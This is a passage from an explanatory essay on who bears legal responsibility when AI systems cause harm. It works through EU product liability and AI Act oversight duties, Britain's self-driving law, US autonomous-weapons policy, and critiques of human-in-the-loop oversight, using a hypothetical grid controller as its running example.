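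Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about the AI. To address this, the enacted version expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. As a result, the law changes less than it first appears. The grid engineers could not plead that the controller acted by itself, but they could still plead that nobody could have foreseen the rule it learned, which is the core of Matthias's argument, or that the operator was at fault for not pressing stop. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors assigned more fault to the user after learning that an AI cannot bear any, and a California jury might likewise assign more to the operator.

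### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability and counts software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. It would answer several of the excuses that the grid firm might offer the family:

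- **The operator should have stopped it.** The maker's liability to the family stays the same even if a third party's act or omission also helped cause the death. National law may let the maker recover some of the money from the utility later.
- **It learned the rule after delivery.** Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A maker also can't escape by showing that the defect arose later if it came from software still within the maker's control.
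- **Our contract excludes liability.** Such a clause has no effect on the family's claim, which removes much of the protection that Nissenbaum called ownership without liability.
- **Another firm was at fault too.** When several firms are liable under the directive, the family can claim the full amount from any of them and leave the firms to argue over shares.

The family would still have to prove that the controller was defective and that the defect caused the death. But a firm facing a plausible claim must disclose relevant evidence, and if it fails to, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume the defect, or its link to the death, if the family shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The firm can try to rebut these presumptions. The rules suit neural networks because even the engineers may be unable to say why the controller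 picked that district.

Strict liability still requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the firm could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a controller that never makes a mistake. If the firm told the utility that 1 notice in 200 would be wrong, a court would have to decide whether that rate was good enough. There is no set standard for this, which also makes it hard to compare learning machines with bridges.

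The directive also exempts defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Proving that a defect was undiscoverable is harder than proving reasonable care, because a fault that every sensible tester would miss may still have been discoverable. Even so, the exemption could leave the family without compensation just when they have nobody to blame. Governments may set up funds for victims who cannot get compensation from anyone, but the directive doesn't require them to.

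### Europe's duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act (2024) specifies what companies must do before an accident. It treats AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity as high-risk, so the grid controller would probably qualify. Under Article 14, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

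These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, such as the grid controller, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The act sets no minimum veto window, so a utility could argue that 60 seconds and a stop button are enough. A better reading is that an operator with nothing to check a notice against cannot oversee the controller effectively, however well the button works. Breaches lead to fines, but the act gives the family no claim for compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, however, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the oversight duties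 apply, a missing gauge could help the family win its case against the maker.

### The person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does more to protect the supervising human. It calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While an authorised self-driving feature is on, prosecutors generally can't charge this person with offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user-in-charge still has to insure the car and keep it roadworthy. The company behind the system must ensure that the car keeps driving safely and legally, and can be prosecuted for hiding or falsifying safety information. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

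The car may ask the user-in-charge to take over. The user's protection from prosecution ends when the time allowed for this runs out, but the company must have designed the car to give enough time and to cope safely if nobody responds. A sleeping user may therefore face prosecution for what happens next, while the company remains answerable if the car does something dangerous because the user was asleep. The grid controller has no safe fallback for an absent operator, since it acts as it would if the operator had agreed.

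The act protects people only in cars that regulators have approved to drive without a person monitoring them. It would not have helped Uber's safety driver in Tempe or the Tesla driver in Florida, who were both supposed to be watching the road. The British government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

### Weapons: a missed deadline and an open question

The AI Act excludes military systems, so the rules for autonomous weapons come mainly from the law of war and each country's policy. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days (by September 3) and to review it every year. No revised version was publicly known as of December 2, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

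The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy, but it has no similar provision about people whom a weapon kills by mistake. It requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that people could correct only after it had fired might meet that definition. The memorandum also directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. The maker can then no longer step in, which is a good reason to hold the armed forces responsible for how they use the system.

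US senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a hasty revision of the directive could weaken testing and lead to the deaths of American troops, allies and civilians. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute that favours faster adoption, argues that the directive should cover software that selects targets as well as the drones that hit them. That change would matter for responsibility because, if software picks the target and a drone only flies to it, a review of the drone may miss the decision that led to someone's death.

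The current directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that American officials have deliberately left vague. Just Security gives an example of the problems this can cause. A commander approves a drone attack on a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt down individual tanks and break the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible. On the view of control that Himmelreich defends, the commander may well be responsible, because withholding approval would have prevented the attack. A court would also have to establish what the commander knew about how the drones would behave.

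Congress may write some of this policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, but does not specify what human judgment would involve. The reporting duty may prove more useful than the general principle, because existing principles are not always enough. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reported in October that a congressional watchdog had found Pentagon AI projects departing from the department's own guidelines.

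International rules are further off. In November 2026, the 128 countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva, where a coalition of campaigners counted 98 countries as supporting or open to a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Jurist reported that the conference gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an agreement, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss hosts called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

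### Duties on the supervisor or on the maker

Lawmakers who want a human to answer for a machine can place duties on the person watching it or on the companies that build and use it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies that take the first approach and argues against relying on it. Green finds that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems appear safe and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the job, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it.

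Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers tend to assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, when it may combine their weaknesses. Lawmakers also often fail to specify what the person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, give reasons, slow the process down or take the blame, and each job needs different skills and working conditions. The grid operator is supposed to correct errors, but with one minute, no gauge and forty notices a shift, the operator would mostly be there to take the blame.

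Making the companies pay also gives them a stronger incentive to prevent errors. Suppose operators fail to stop 44 mistaken cuts a year and each does $50,000 of harm, or $2.2 million in total. The maker could halve the error rate for $1 million a year. If it pays for all the harm, the improvement saves it $1.1 million and is worth making. If it pays only a third, because courts assign the rest to the operator, it saves about $370,000 and has no financial reason to act. A utility that paid the other two-thirds could demand a better controller and help to fund it, but an operator has neither the money nor the bargaining power.

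Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed treating AI systems like dogs, whose owners answer for them. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, explains that the proposal sorts systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. A medical system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs close regulation but has an owner. A dangerous system that nobody controls is like a wolf. The grid controller is a pit bull, and its owner is the utility. The operator is more like a hired dog walker, and should answer for lapses in supervising the controller but not for the decision to use it.

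The case for placing a legal duty on human supervisors is still good. A good operator stops many mistaken cuts, and may have information that the controller lacks, such as which patient has just come home from hospital. Skitka's experiments suggest that people check more carefully when they have to justify their actions. In war, a soldier can refuse an unlawful order. If the law required nothing of supervisors, a utility might leave the control room empty to save on salaries.

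The operator's duty should be small enough for a person to fulfil. The operator should have to look at the gauge, press stop when it plainly contradicts the notice, and report when notices arrive too fast to check. The maker and the utility should pay for the mistakes that get through, and the utility should have to prove that its operators can catch the others. If the operators noticed only two of the last ten mistakes the utility planted as drills, a regulator should not count those operators as a safeguard.
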